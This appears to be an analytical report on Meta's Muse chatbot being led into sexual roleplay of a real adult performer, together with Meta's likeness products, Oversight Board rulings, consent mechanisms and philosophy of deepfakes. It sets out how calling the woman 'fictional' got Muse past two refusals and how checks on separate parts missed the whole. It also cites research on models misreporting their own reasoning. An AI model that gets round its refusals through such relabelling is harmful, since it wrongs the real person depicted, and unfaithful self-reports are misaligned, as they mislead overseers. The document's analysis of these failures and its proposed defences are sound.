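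Meta could investigate the checks itself. Its records should show whether any classifier flagged part of Vanniall's conversation, and it could run the same classifiers on the whole transcript. If they flagged the whole but none of the parts, that would show the checks failed because they judged each part separately.

On present evidence, the word "fictional" best explains the change of answer. Muse twice refused to impersonate the woman under her own name, then agreed when she was described differently. Too few messages had passed for distance from the refusals to be a convincing cause, though pressure may have contributed. Separate checks would then explain why the scene continued. This judgement rests on one published conversation, and a few dozen controlled ones could easily overturn it.

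### What Muse's admission can prove

Cole paraphrases Muse's admission without quoting it or the question that prompted it. The wording of both matters, because a leading question such as "You knew that was wrong, didn't you?" encourages agreement rather than the assessment that "Was that scene acceptable?" asks for.

When a user asks a chatbot why it did something, it generates the answer the same way as any other reply. It may draw on traces of its earlier processing, or it may only reread the transcript and infer what a chatbot in that position would plausibly have known, and the reply looks the same either way.

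In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, when no one was accusing them of anything, and it still usually left out something that had influenced them. An explanation that a model gives afterwards to an unhappy user deserves at least as much suspicion.

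The other study, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives some reason not to dismiss such reports entirely. Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, closer to Muse's case, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also planted the word's concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. A model's account of its intentions can therefore depend on its earlier internal state and still be false.

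These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may report on themselves more accurately. Zhang's more recent results suggest another reason to be cautious about saying that Muse "knew" the relevant rule. Zhang's models could state what a character was able to perceive, but their characters still went beyond those limits. Even if Muse had the rule available throughout the scene, "knew" might mean only that it would have answered correctly if asked, which is much less than the word implies about a person.

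The admission can't establish that Muse identified the violation while it was writing, or show what anyone at Meta knew. At most, it shows that Muse could identify the problem when a user raised it, which suggests that the conversation contained enough information for a model to do so. To check whether Muse was just agreeing with the user, researchers could give fresh copies of it the transcript with a neutral question, alongside transcripts of innocent scenes. If Muse also reported violations in the innocent scenes, its admission would be worthless as evidence.

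### Remedies and their cost to fiction

The most direct remedy is to have a second model review the whole conversation, including the pictures, before each explicit reply and check whether the character represents an identifiable living person, whatever the user calls her. This would address both the "fictional" label and the use of separate checks. It would require more computing, and another system would process people's sexual conversations. Meta could limit the intrusion by running the reviewer inside the user's own virtual machine, as it does with Sentinel.

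A reviewer will also interrupt harmless stories. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 18% (1 − 0.99^20) of harmless scenes with 20 replies. That would be a nuisance if Muse only rewrote the flagged reply, but if Muse ended the scene, as the earlier calculation supports, all of those scenes would stop for no good reason. A sensible compromise might be to pause at the first flag, check the scene more carefully, and end it only if the second check confirms the problem.

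After Muse declines to write a sexual scene about someone, Meta could also store that refusal outside the conversation, compare every later character with that person, and block the reply if they match. Unlike a reminder in the conversation, this wouldn't depend on the model giving enough weight to earlier text. A reminder would probably be too weak. When Laban and colleagues had a simulated user repeat everything said so far with each new message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it received the whole task in one message.

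A user who accepts a refusal and then asks for a character who really is invented has complied, and shouldn't remain under suspicion for months because Muse has a long memory. *FIGS* distinguishes giving way to empty pressure from changing position for a valid reason. A character with a different face, career and history is a valid reason, but a new name alone isn't. The record of the refusal should therefore apply only to characters who resemble the woman in question.

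A gentler option would be for Muse to start an invented character in a new conversation, without the profile and pictures of the real woman it had just been discussing. In an analogous case, Zhang found that the mistakes stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. The change would hardly inconvenience a novelist. It would protect obscure people better than famous ones, because the model has learned about famous people in training, and in either case a persistent user could type the details in again.

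Lu and colleagues limited how far the model's internal activity could move from its assistant manner. This cut harmful replies to persona-based requests by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measured whether the model could still write a convincing villain. Pulling every character towards a helpful assistant could well make fiction duller, including fiction with no sex or real people. Wei and colleagues document how unsafe character services are, but they also say that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth.

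A check that covered only explicit scenes about identifiable living people would spare most writers, including historical novelists and most political satirists. It would still stop a woman using Muse to write a frank memoir of her marriage, since her former husband, like Vanniall, is a real person who hasn't agreed to be depicted. Meta would have to decide whether to make an exception for her, which a pushy fan could exploit by claiming to be writing a memoir too.

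## How Meta's AI products have used real people's names and faces

Nothing suggests that Meta specifically prepared Muse to play Vanniall. A general-purpose system can still imitate a specific person by using what it finds online, what its model learned in training, photographs, and whatever the user types in. Several earlier Meta products also used real people's names or faces, sometimes without their agreement.

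### How a system imitates someone it was not built to imitate

The simplest method, which works for anyone with a public profile, is to look the person up. The model writes a search query, and software runs it and adds the results to the conversation. Muse almost certainly did this with Vanniall, because Cole reports that it quoted an October article, which is probably too recent for the model to have learned about in training.

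A model can also learn a lot about a person in training. After processing thousands of interviews with an actor, it can reproduce her turns of phrase without searching. With less famous people, it tends to fill the gaps with what is typical of similar people. Muse's version of Vanniall may therefore have been partly a generic adult performer. That could help explain why the character agreed to everything, although the fan's instructions would explain it too.

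Image models learn from pictures and their captions. Creative Collaboration's *Meta's new AI image generator* (2023) reports that Meta trained an earlier model, Emu, on 1.1 billion publicly visible Facebook and Instagram images. This doesn't show what Meta trained Muse Image on, or whether either model could produce a given Instagram user's face from a name alone. A model normally has to be trained on many captioned pictures of a person before it can do that.

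An image generator can use reference photos to depict a woman who wasn't in its training data. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by a written description. To include a particular face, the software converts a photo of it into numbers that represent its recognisable features, which also guide each step. *ComposeMe* (2025) presents a diffusion model that takes the face, hairstyle and outfit from separate sets of reference images and combines them in an imagined scene. Developers don't have to retrain such a model for each new person, so a stranger with a few clear photos online is nearly as easy to depict as a film star.

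Muse Image also accepts reference photos, though its internal design may differ. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), it can combine many input images, including images of people and clothing, and it learned to search the web for visual references. In principle, a user could name a woman and have the software find pictures of her. It isn't known whether this happened in Vanniall's test, or whether the Muse agent used Muse Image at all.

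Axios reports that users can also name their agent, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicates. Unless Meta checks these choices, users could make Muse resemble someone they know without asking for a roleplay.

### Celebrity characters with and without permission

In 2023, Meta gave chatbots the faces of celebrities who had agreed to take part. VICE tried several and found that each had a different name from the celebrity it looked like. Billie, a "ride-or-die older sister", had Kendall Jenner's face, and a detective called Amber had Paris Hilton's. A travel expert called Lorena had Padma Lakshmi's face and gave advice that VICE thought Lakshmi herself might plausibly give.

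These characters were close to fictional doubles, but they were acceptable because the celebrities had agreed. VICE thought the new names helped protect the celebrities if a chatbot wrote something offensive, but it missed that people would want such a chatbot as an approximation of a specific person. Vanniall's fans wanted this because they were practising for her, so a character with a different name was useful to them only if it still resembled her.

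Meta retired the celebrity characters in 2024, the year it began letting the public design their own chatbots. That July it also introduced "Imagine Me", which makes images based on the user's own photos, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Launches AI Selfie Generator ‘Imagine Me’* (2024). This raises few problems of consent when used as intended, because the person asking for the picture is also the person in it.

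The chatbots that users designed caused more trouble. In August 2025, Reuters reported finding dozens on Meta's platforms that imitated celebrities without permission, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. According to TechRound, when Reuters tested them over several weeks, many insisted that they were the real stars, made sexual advances and invited users to meet them, and some produced lifelike intimate pictures. MEXC's *Meta caught in storm of unauthorized creation of flirty chatbot* reports that users built most of the chatbots, but a Meta employee built a few, and that even some "parody" versions of Swift insisted that they were the real singer.

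Meta admitted to Reuters that the chatbots shouldn't have generated sexual content, and removed about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the story appeared. But it continued to permit AI images of public figures. In 2025, the problem was mainly that Meta hadn't enforced its own limits on sexual material, and Muse's refusals suggest that the same was true in November 2026.

Removing chatbots was more useful in 2025 than it would be now. Somebody had built each imitation of Swift in advance and shared it with other users, so Meta or a journalist could find it. Muse created its imitation of Vanniall on request, inside one user's conversation, so Meta has no public page to take down, and another user can ask for the same thing.

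### The Muse Image feature of July 2026

Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Anyone using it in Meta AI, the company's general assistant, could tag any adult's public Instagram account and get pictures based on that person's likeness. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta included these accounts unless their owners opted out, and didn't tell people when somebody made a picture of them. *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes unconfirmed claims by some users that the setting switched itself back on after they opted out.

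Meta told critics that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections were meant for the worst uses, but a woman might reasonably object to a stranger putting her in any invented scene. She also couldn't check whether the protections had worked, because she wouldn't know the pictures existed.

The Hollywood talent agency CAA objected the day after the launch. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) quotes the agency's demand that nobody's name, image, likeness, voice or creative work be used without "clear, documented consent". SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told its members on 9 July to opt out. In *An Open Letter to Meta*, Louderback (2026), who edits a newsletter about the creator economy, called the feature an attack on every creator, "no matter how small", and urged Meta to add a creators' ombudsman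 to its leadership team.

Meta withdrew the feature on the afternoon of 10 July. It added a note to its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), conceding that the feature had "missed the mark". Timestamps on Meta's post show that the withdrawal came a little over three days after the launch, though many accounts say four.

Riverfront Times' *Here’s Why Meta Killed the AI Feature That Stole Your Content* argues that adult creators had made the same complaint about consent for years, and that Meta moved quickly only because CAA and SAG-AFTRA joined in. The order of events fits this explanation. But the feature also affected everyone with a public account, and ordinary users protested loudly, so it's hard to know how much support from CAA and SAG-AFTRA mattered. Vanniall's case may test the argument better, since it involves an adult performer whom no large agency has publicly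 defended.

The withdrawal made depicting a stranger less convenient but didn't prevent it. According to PPC Land (2026), users can still upload photos of a specific person for the model to include in a new picture. Anyone can save a photo from a public Instagram page and upload it in perhaps a minute. The main improvement is that Meta no longer fetches the photos itself. Louderback says Meta didn't delete the pictures people had already made, and PPC Land reports that Meta hasn't disclosed how many there were.

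Pictures made with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on its website also carry Content Seal, an invisible watermark that Meta says survives cropping and screenshots. It could help a woman prove that a picture of her is AI-generated. But the watermark doesn't record whether she agreed to the picture, and she has to find the picture before she can check it.

### The Oversight Board on deepfakes of ordinary people

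Two weeks before Meta launched Muse Image, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, advised the company on how to protect people who aren't famous. The advice came in a ruling, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, about an eight-second clip that a user posted on Instagram in September 2025. The clip showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. One of her friends told the Board that the clip was AI-generated and impersonated her without her consent.

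Meta's software had flagged the clip and two users had reported it, but nobody at the company reviewed it until the Board took up the case. Meta then decided to leave it up for adults only. Its rule on nonconsensual intimate imagery has three conditions. The image must be non-commercial and made in a private setting, it must show someone nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose or act, and there must be a sign that the person didn't consent. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the clip if the woman had reported it herself, but she had already closed her account.

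The Board overturned Meta's decision, reasoning that AI-generated impersonation is nonconsensual by default. It recommended that Meta treat sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person did not consent. It also recommended letting users name "connected accounts", such as friends or relatives, that could report such material for them. Its only other new recommendation was to give AI-generated sexualised impersonation its own category in reporting forms worldwide. Moon (2026), in *The Oversight Board Says Meta Needs To Do More*, notes that Meta's form for reporting deepfake intimate imagery was open only to residents of Texas and Florida.

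While the Board was considering the case, Meta had argued that it can't reliably verify whether someone who reports an image on another person's behalf has that person's permission, and that false reports could lead it to remove images consenting adults had shared. This is a real problem, especially for adult performers, who already complain that Meta removes too much. Connected accounts would largely solve it, because the woman would choose her own representatives. But she would have to choose them in advance, and most people probably wouldn't.

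Meta is bound by the Oversight Board's ruling on the clip, but not by its recommendations. In September the Board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decision included nine recommendations. Meta evidently still hadn't satisfied the Board by then.

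Meta's three conditions have an extra weakness in Vanniall's case. A moderator could reject her report of a generated picture both because an adult performer's pictures are often commercial and because a convention isn't a private setting. The Board's recommendation would add a new sign of missing consent but leave the other two conditions in place.

The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* treats intimate imagery and impersonation as separate harms and recommends a policy for each. Of the two, only an impersonation policy could cover a written scene in which Muse plays Vanniall. Under either policy, moderation depends on somebody reporting the material, and the only person who normally sees a private chat with Muse is the user who asked for it.

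### Opt-out, permission and matching

To protect people from being imitated in private chats, a company has to act before its system produces anything. It can allow imitation of a person until they object, forbid it until they agree, or compare each output with the faces of people who have registered.

The July feature was opt-out. This design is cheap for the company and lets satirists depict anyone who hasn't objected, but everyone else has to find settings in products they may never have heard of. Vanniall knew that fans were imitating her but didn't know which products they used. If Muse had offered a way to opt out of sexual roleplay, she would probably have used it after criticising Muse in October, but it wouldn't have protected a woman who had never heard of Muse. Opting out of the July feature wouldn't have helped Vanniall much either, because it concerned Instagram photos and didn't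 affect what Muse wrote.

Meta already uses a permission system for people's likenesses in two other products, the Meta AI app and Vibes, which makes AI-generated videos. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains that a user photographs herself in the app, can add a recording of her voice, and chooses who may depict her: only herself, followers she approves, all followers she follows back, or everyone. Meta notifies her when somebody uses her likeness, and she can delete the result, even an unposted draft. Blocking someone stops him from making new images of her, but the old ones remain until she deletes them.

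OpenAI's video app Sora launched in September 2025 with a similar feature called cameo. People recorded themselves to confirm their identity and chose who could put them in videos. OpenAI soon let them add written limits as well, such as a ban on political videos. It announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, but the written limits are still a good idea. Meta's four settings control who may use a likeness, but Vanniall objected mostly to what Muse did with hers, and she might be happy to let any fan make other kinds of images, such as one of her as an astronaut.

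If Muse had required permission for every imitation, it would have declined to play Vanniall at the first request. Meta's existing system would have done much less, because it covers images and videos, with no mention of written characters. It also relies on users to tag the person, so a user could get around it by uploading an untagged photo of her, unless the software checks whose face is in it.

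Requiring permission for every depiction would restrict satire, since few politicians would agree to let strangers mock them. It would also stop students from practising debates against an imitation of a politician. Requiring permission only for sexual material would avoid most of these problems. A permission requirement has a considerable privacy advantage because people who don't want to be depicted don't have to do anything, although anyone who wants to be depicted has to give Meta their face and perhaps their voice.

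YouTube's likeness detection is the best-known example of matching. A creator supplies an identity document and a short video of her face, and software looks for that face in other people's videos. She reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them. YouTube considers whether a video is parody before deciding. It introduced the system in October 2025 and has been widening access since.

YouTube's design would have needed changes to help Vanniall, because it searches uploaded videos, and Muse's pictures appeared in a private chat. Meta would have to compare each picture with registered faces before showing it. If Vanniall's face had been registered, this could have stopped pictures that resembled her even if the user gave the character another name.

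Meta's existing method, which checks for copies of known abusive images stored in a bank, is less useful here. In a 2024 case described in the Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta's Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, Meta said it had added a fake image of an American public figure to the bank because of media reports. The other woman in the case had no such coverage, and most private people wouldn't either. Even if Vanniall's deepfakes were in the bank, Meta would miss a newly generated picture of her because it wouldn't be a copy of a stored image.

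Comparing faces brings its own errors, which increase with the number of people registered. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and that its errors are independent. If *N* people have registered, the chance that a picture of an invented woman matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

With 10,000 people registered, that is about 1%, rising to about 63% with a million. Meta could require a closer match, but it would then miss more pictures that do show a registered person. A woman who resembles a well-known performer might also be unable to make pictures of herself.

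Muse could avoid most of these errors by comparing a picture only with people the user had mentioned. Vanniall's "fan" had asked for her by name, so one comparison would have been enough. Meta could even use her public photos as the reference, so she wouldn't have to register. But it would then be running face recognition on people without their consent, even though the purpose would be to protect them from another nonconsensual use of their faces.

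Face matching also can't catch impersonation in text, and Muse's roleplay was mostly text. Software could compare a character's name, career and history with those of registered people, but it would make more mistakes than face matching because many women share a first name and a profession. I expect a permission rule would work best for sexual roleplay, because it can apply as soon as a user names someone and it protects people who have never heard of Muse.

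## Whether sexual roleplay of a real person wrongs her when no one else sees it

A rule requiring permission for sexual roleplay makes sense only if a woman has some claim over a scene she will never read. Many people would doubt that she does. People fantasise about colleagues, neighbours and film stars without asking them, and hardly anyone objects if they keep it to themselves. A man who imagines Vanniall agreeing to everything has an unrealistic fantasy, but he doesn't seem to owe her an apology. If a private chat with Muse is just a fantasy typed out, he doesn't owe her one for that either, and Meta's October defence of adult chat covers her case after all.

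### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman turned this comparison into a puzzle in 2020 and named it the "pervert's dilemma". His central case, which Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, takes up again, concerns a man who feeds a woman's public photos into software and makes a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video. Öhman thinks most people would still say that the man has done something wrong. But then they seem to hold three beliefs that can't all be true:

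1. Making the video without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about her without her consent is normally fine.
3. If nobody else can ever find out, there is no morally important difference between the video and the fantasy.

Anyone who wants to keep the first two beliefs has to find a relevant difference between the fantasy and the video. The difference can't be effort, since an elaborate fantasy can take more work than a few clicks. The video is a file on a computer, but that doesn't obviously matter if only its maker can open it.

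Öhman had no survey showing that most people share his reaction, and opinion may be more divided than he assumed. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, studied Reddit discussions started by people who had made such material, by its victims and by bystanders. Some replies offered support or moral reflection, but others played down the harm or showed a fascination with the technology. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, but their replies suggest that the first belief needs an argument.

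Öhman accepts that a single, perfectly secret video is no worse than a fantasy. He thinks the wrong lies in the practice as a whole, in which men mostly make pornography out of women and so help reduce women to sexual objects. A 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace fits this description. It found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces (cited in Benn, 2025, *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*).

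Kirkpatrick objects that Öhman's solution explains why deepfake pornography is bad for women but not what is wrong with any one video. A rich, white, heterosexual man would also have a grievance if somebody made such a video of him, and sexism against women can't be the reason. The solution also doesn't quite match Vanniall's complaint. She could object as one of many women whom the practice demeans, but she was objecting to what Muse did with her in particular.

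### Looking for the difference

Some philosophers reply that people have rights over their own faces. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, judges a deepfake mainly by whether the person shown would object, but also by whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She starts from Kant's principle that we shouldn't treat people merely as means to our own ends, and adds that faces and voices are special because other people recognise us by them and we present ourselves through them. Whoever makes a realistic fake of a woman takes over how she presents herself and makes her appear to do things she would refuse to do. De Ruiter concludes that the woman has a right to digital self-representation, which protects her against realistic fakes she would object to.

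De Ruiter collects persuasive testimony about the use of women's faces from women who found themselves in pornographic deepfakes. One described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" But these women had seen the videos. According to de Ruiter, a pornographic deepfake wrongs the woman in it even if she is the only person who ever sees it. In Öhman's case, the only viewer is the man who made the video. If the wrong consists in interfering with how a woman appears to others, it is harder to identify when no one else sees the video.

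The right also covers only realistic images and voices, which de Ruiter contrasts with the made-up stories in books and cartoons. It could cover Muse's pictures of Vanniall, but Muse's text is closer to a story in a book.

The philosophers Story and Jenkins, in a 2023 argument that Kirkpatrick also discusses, hold that a person has a right that others not tamper with her social identity, roughly who she is in the eyes of the people she deals with, because she has an interest in shaping her own relationships. Posting a fake video of her violates that right. Making one and keeping it private may not, since the maker needn't be trying to change how anyone sees her. They conclude that private use is worrying but perhaps not wrong in itself. Their position is consistent, but it avoids the dilemma by giving up the belief Öhman wanted to explain, that the secret video is wrong.

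Kirkpatrick tries to defend that belief by pointing out that some acts are wrong without harming anyone. A trespasser who crosses your land and damages nothing has still wronged you, and so has a friend who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph you. Both violate your authority to decide whether they may do these things, which matters to you apart from anything you gain by it. Kirkpatrick thinks we have the same authority over our faces and voices. Software that uses a woman's features to create a new performance overrides her authority, even if she never learns of it.

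This reasoning could easily apply too widely, so Kirkpatrick considers someone who paints a celebrity from a photo and someone who fantasises over a yearbook picture. Kirkpatrick replies that the painter interprets the celebrity through his own skill, while a deepfake generates a performance from her own features. The person fantasising makes nothing outside his head, where the rules people set for one another don't apply. The reply about fantasy is convincing, but the one about painting is less so, because a skilled painter and an image model could produce the same picture, and the woman in it might reasonably ask why the painter's labour makes it acceptable. Kirkpatrick also admits that people who see nothing wrong with a secret deepfake may not be persuaded.

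Benn argues that making a sexual image of people requires their consent to the image, even if they consented to the sex. For example, a couple secretly filmed in a rented flat agreed to have sex but not to be filmed. An image can be "of" a woman because it resembles her or because it derives from a photo of her, and editing the photo normally removes neither connection. A pornographic deepfake of her therefore needs her consent, just as a real film does. Benn doesn't base this argument on privacy, because a public photo reveals nothing private and the faked sex never happened.

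But a fantasy about Vanniall also resembles her, at least to the man who has it, and it is based on pictures he has seen. So Benn still needs a reason to treat thoughts differently from images, and Kirkpatrick's seems the best available.

### When a company writes the other half

These philosophers mostly discuss pictures, video and sound, but Muse's roleplay consisted mainly of words. If a man wrote the whole scene himself in a diary and then burned it, it would be hard to say what he had done to Vanniall that a daydream doesn't do. Roleplay with Muse differs from the diary because the chatbot writes part of the scene.

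The usual reasons for leaving fantasies alone don't apply to Muse's half of the roleplay. People often have thoughts they didn't choose, and a society that punished them for it would be unbearable. But Meta decides in advance what Muse may write, and when Muse declines to play a real woman, the user can still imagine whatever he likes. Meta already instructs Muse to refuse plenty of other requests, so it can't claim a right to freedom of thought on Muse's behalf.

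If a man paid a ghostwriter to send him explicit messages in a colleague's name, with pictures of her attached, the ghostwriter couldn't excuse this by saying that the fantasy belonged to the client. Muse can't be blamed as a person can, so the responsibility falls on Meta, which built it and runs it. Muse looked a woman up, answered in her name and escalated the scene, which weakens any defense that Meta only supplies a tool, like a pencil.

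Öhman's argument about the practice as a whole also applies better to Meta than to its users. One user's scene makes almost no difference to how society treats women, but Meta sets the policy for every scene that Muse writes, so it can't claim that its contribution is too small to matter.

Real chats don't meet Öhman's conditions of secrecy, either. A user can copy the text or show it to friends, and some fans told Vanniall that they were practising on chatbots. Even Story and Jenkins, who are the most lenient about private use, would have less reason to be lenient about these chats.

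It is therefore easier to show that Meta acts wrongly by offering such roleplay than that each user does by asking for it. How serious the wrong is depends on the woman's complaint. Vanniall's case raises at least four complaints, and some could be valid even if others are not.

### Her identity

Muse labelled its character fictional, but the character still depicted Vanniall, because the user had asked for her by name and Muse had gathered material about her before writing the scene. The label would be a good defence if the resemblance were accidental. Benn borrows an example of accidental resemblance from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and doesn't mean to depict anyone.

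Benn's remark that "Fictions can wrong real people" is about images, however. Extending it to words would imply that frank memoirs and some novels wrong the people they depict, even if it applied only to sexual material.

Unlike most fiction, a roleplay lets the user direct the simulated woman as she answers. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, use the term "virtual domination" for what deepfake pornography does to the particular women it targets. The term may fit an obedient chatbot even better than a video, because a man watching a video can only choose what to watch, whereas Vanniall's "fan" told the character not to refuse anything and then enjoyed her compliance.

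A woman's complaint that private sexual roleplay wrongs her is strong where Muse supplied pictures of her, because accounts of rights over one's face were designed for pictures. Her complaint is weaker if Muse sent only text, but still reasonable. Muse had already told the user how much she objected to deepfakes of herself, which strengthens her complaint.

### A false picture of what she would accept

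Deception is one of de Ruiter's three tests, and on a simple reading Muse doesn't deceive the user. He knows he is talking to software, so he doesn't believe that Vanniall had sex with him on a convention floor. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) describes a growing body of scholarship that locates the central harm of sexual deepfakes in making and circulating them without consent, rather than in deceiving viewers.

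But someone can know that a scene never happened and still draw conclusions from it about what a woman is like, especially if he has asked to practise, as Vanniall's "fan" did.

This complaint also challenges Kirkpatrick's argument that a fake leaves a woman's social identity intact if it never spreads. The argument seems right when the only viewer is a stranger who will never meet her. But a man about to queue at her table is one of the people she deals with, and his false idea of her may be enough to damage her dealings with him, even if nobody else shares it.

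MIT Technology Review reports a similar worry among adult performers, who fear that deepfakes of them might perform sex acts they never agreed to, or even scam their fans. In both cases, what the double does matters as well as its existence.

Vanniall objected to the character's behaviour partly on behalf of women in general. She told Cole that any woman would be "terrified by the representation of their responses".

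The complaint fails against users who treat the scene as a game, and there may be many of them. But if a user says he wants to learn how to talk to a real woman, that is good evidence that he isn't treating it as a game.

### Rehearsal for a real meeting

Vanniall isn't alone in fearing what such a fan might do at a real convention. In InnovationAus' *Taken*, a republished Reuters investigation of Meta's earlier celebrity chatbots, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA says that stalkers are already a significant security concern for stars, and that it is "readily apparent" how a chatbot with a real person's image and words could go wrong for people who are already obsessed. He represents performers and was campaigning for a law to protect them, but he also has more experience of their stalkers than most people.

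Their warnings describe a plausible route to harm, in which a man practises with a compliant copy of a woman, expects compliance from her and takes her refusal as part of the game. But neither of them measures how often this happens, and the argument mainly lacks an estimate of how much this kind of rehearsal changes behaviour.

Benn notes that a causal connection between pornography and harm has been very hard to establish, and deliberately builds an argument that doesn't depend on one. One difficulty is that men who already ignore refusals may be drawn to material in which nobody refuses. A survey would then find a correlation even if the material didn't change their behavior. Findings about pornography also might not apply to roleplay, since a film doesn't answer its viewer or take the name of a woman he is about to meet.

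An experiment could avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning adult volunteers to practise with an invented character who sets limits, one who never does, or neither, and testing a week later how well they recognise a polite refusal. It would need about 390 people in each group, which is feasible, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups at the usual 5% threshold.

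Measuring actual misconduct would be far harder because it is rare. Suppose that one fan in 1,000 grabs a performer at a convention, and that rehearsal raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. With the same threshold and the same chance of detection, the number of fans needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With these figures, *n* comes to about 78,000. Yet if 10,000 fans rehearsed, the same increase would mean 15 assaults where there would have been 10. So a study of ordinary size could easily find nothing even if the danger were real. The figures are invented, and they don't show that the danger is real either.

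The opposite effect is also possible. People often rehearse difficult conversations, and a shy fan who has practised saying hello might be calmer and more considerate when he meets Vanniall. The friendly convention meeting that Muse first agreed to could have helped in this way, especially if the character had said when he was standing too close. Some men might also use an explicit chat as an outlet and feel less need to pressure anyone in person. These benefits are as speculative as the feared harms and should be held to the same standard of evidence.

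The two possibilities call for different responses, though. Users would keep nearly all the benefits of practice if Muse played an invented character or one who set limits, while the risks fall on a woman who gets nothing in return. A company doesn't need proof of harm to decline to make a compliant copy of someone whose whereabouts are public, but it would need better evidence before claiming that such copies cause assaults.

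### Lost income

Besides videos, many adult performers sell attention through messages and custom requests, and a chatbot that imitates one of them offers a substitute for that attention. MIT Technology Review found creators who feared that the unauthorised use of their bodies would hurt them financially, though this doesn't establish how much, if anything, they would lose.

Competition alone doesn't wrong anyone. If a fan cancels his subscription to a performer because he prefers talking to an invented character, she is worse off, but she had no right to his business. Her complaint is much stronger if the product attracts him by imitating her. Meta then benefits from the name and persona she spent years building, without paying her. It benefits even if the chat is free, as long as the chat keeps him using Muse.

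Lost income is therefore mostly a consequence of using her identity, and it is a weak basis for the rest of the case. It doesn't apply to a nurse or a student who has never sold anything. It also wouldn't apply to a performer who gained subscribers because fans tried the chatbot first. Even then, Vanniall would presumably still object to the scene on the convention floor.

### Whether performers have already consented

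Some people will think that Vanniall gave up these complaints when she became an adult performer, and this view has some merit. She sells sexual material to strangers, so it's fair to assume she accepts that they fantasise about her. Muse's answer, that her work boundaries weren't personal consent, concerned a private encounter. It doesn't quite settle whether someone who performs for the public has agreed to further performances by a copy.

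Benn's account of consent suggests that she hasn't consented. Consent to a sexual act doesn't cover filming it, and consent to filming doesn't cover every later use of the film. Benn also denies that people sign such rights away by accepting a website's terms, saying that consent to sexual images isn't a "blank cheque". Few users read those terms or could realistically refuse them, and sexual consent follows stricter rules than most other kinds. For example, a relative can sometimes approve an operation for an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree to pornography on her behalf.

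Kirkpatrick tests this with a case that seems as favourable as possible to the imitator. Someone hires a body double to re-enact a porn actor's existing scene frame by frame, then puts the actor's face on the double. The result shows nothing the actor hasn't already done in public, so it doesn't reveal a secret or damage the actor's reputation. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, and compares it to forging a cheque. If you owe me £50 and I forge your signature on a cheque for that amount, I've taken only what you owed me, but the decision to pay was yours.

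The duplicate scene may not be a very serious wrong. The cheque comparison assumes that the actor's authority extends to copies of the performance, which is the point in dispute. But Vanniall's case is much easier to make and doesn't depend on that point, because the character didn't repeat anything she had agreed to film. It had sex with a fan, in a place where she says she never would, after she had complained publicly about deepfakes.

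A performer may even have more reason to care about the limits of her consent, because she negotiates them for a living. In the MIT Technology Review article, a creator named Jennifer describes finding a deepfake that used her body. She had never seen anyone ask whether this might be traumatic for the person whose body was used. If agreeing to be filmed meant consenting to every later use of the footage, she would have had no reason to be upset.

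### Licensed AI twins

A licensed AI twin is a chatbot or image model of a real person who has agreed to it, usually for payment. Lily Phillips, a British adult performer, sells one. Her fans can have a sexual conversation with an imitation of her without overriding her wishes. Her consent removes the complaint about identity, and her earnings from the twin remove most of the complaint about income. Licensed twins also weaken the case for unauthorised imitations, since a fan who wants to chat with an artificial performer can choose an imitation of someone who has agreed.

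Kirkpatrick holds that a person can consent to a deepfake even if it will harm her, and that its maker then does her no wrong. That is plausible for a finished video she can watch before approving it. But a chatbot generates new replies for every user, so she can't see in advance what she is agreeing to.

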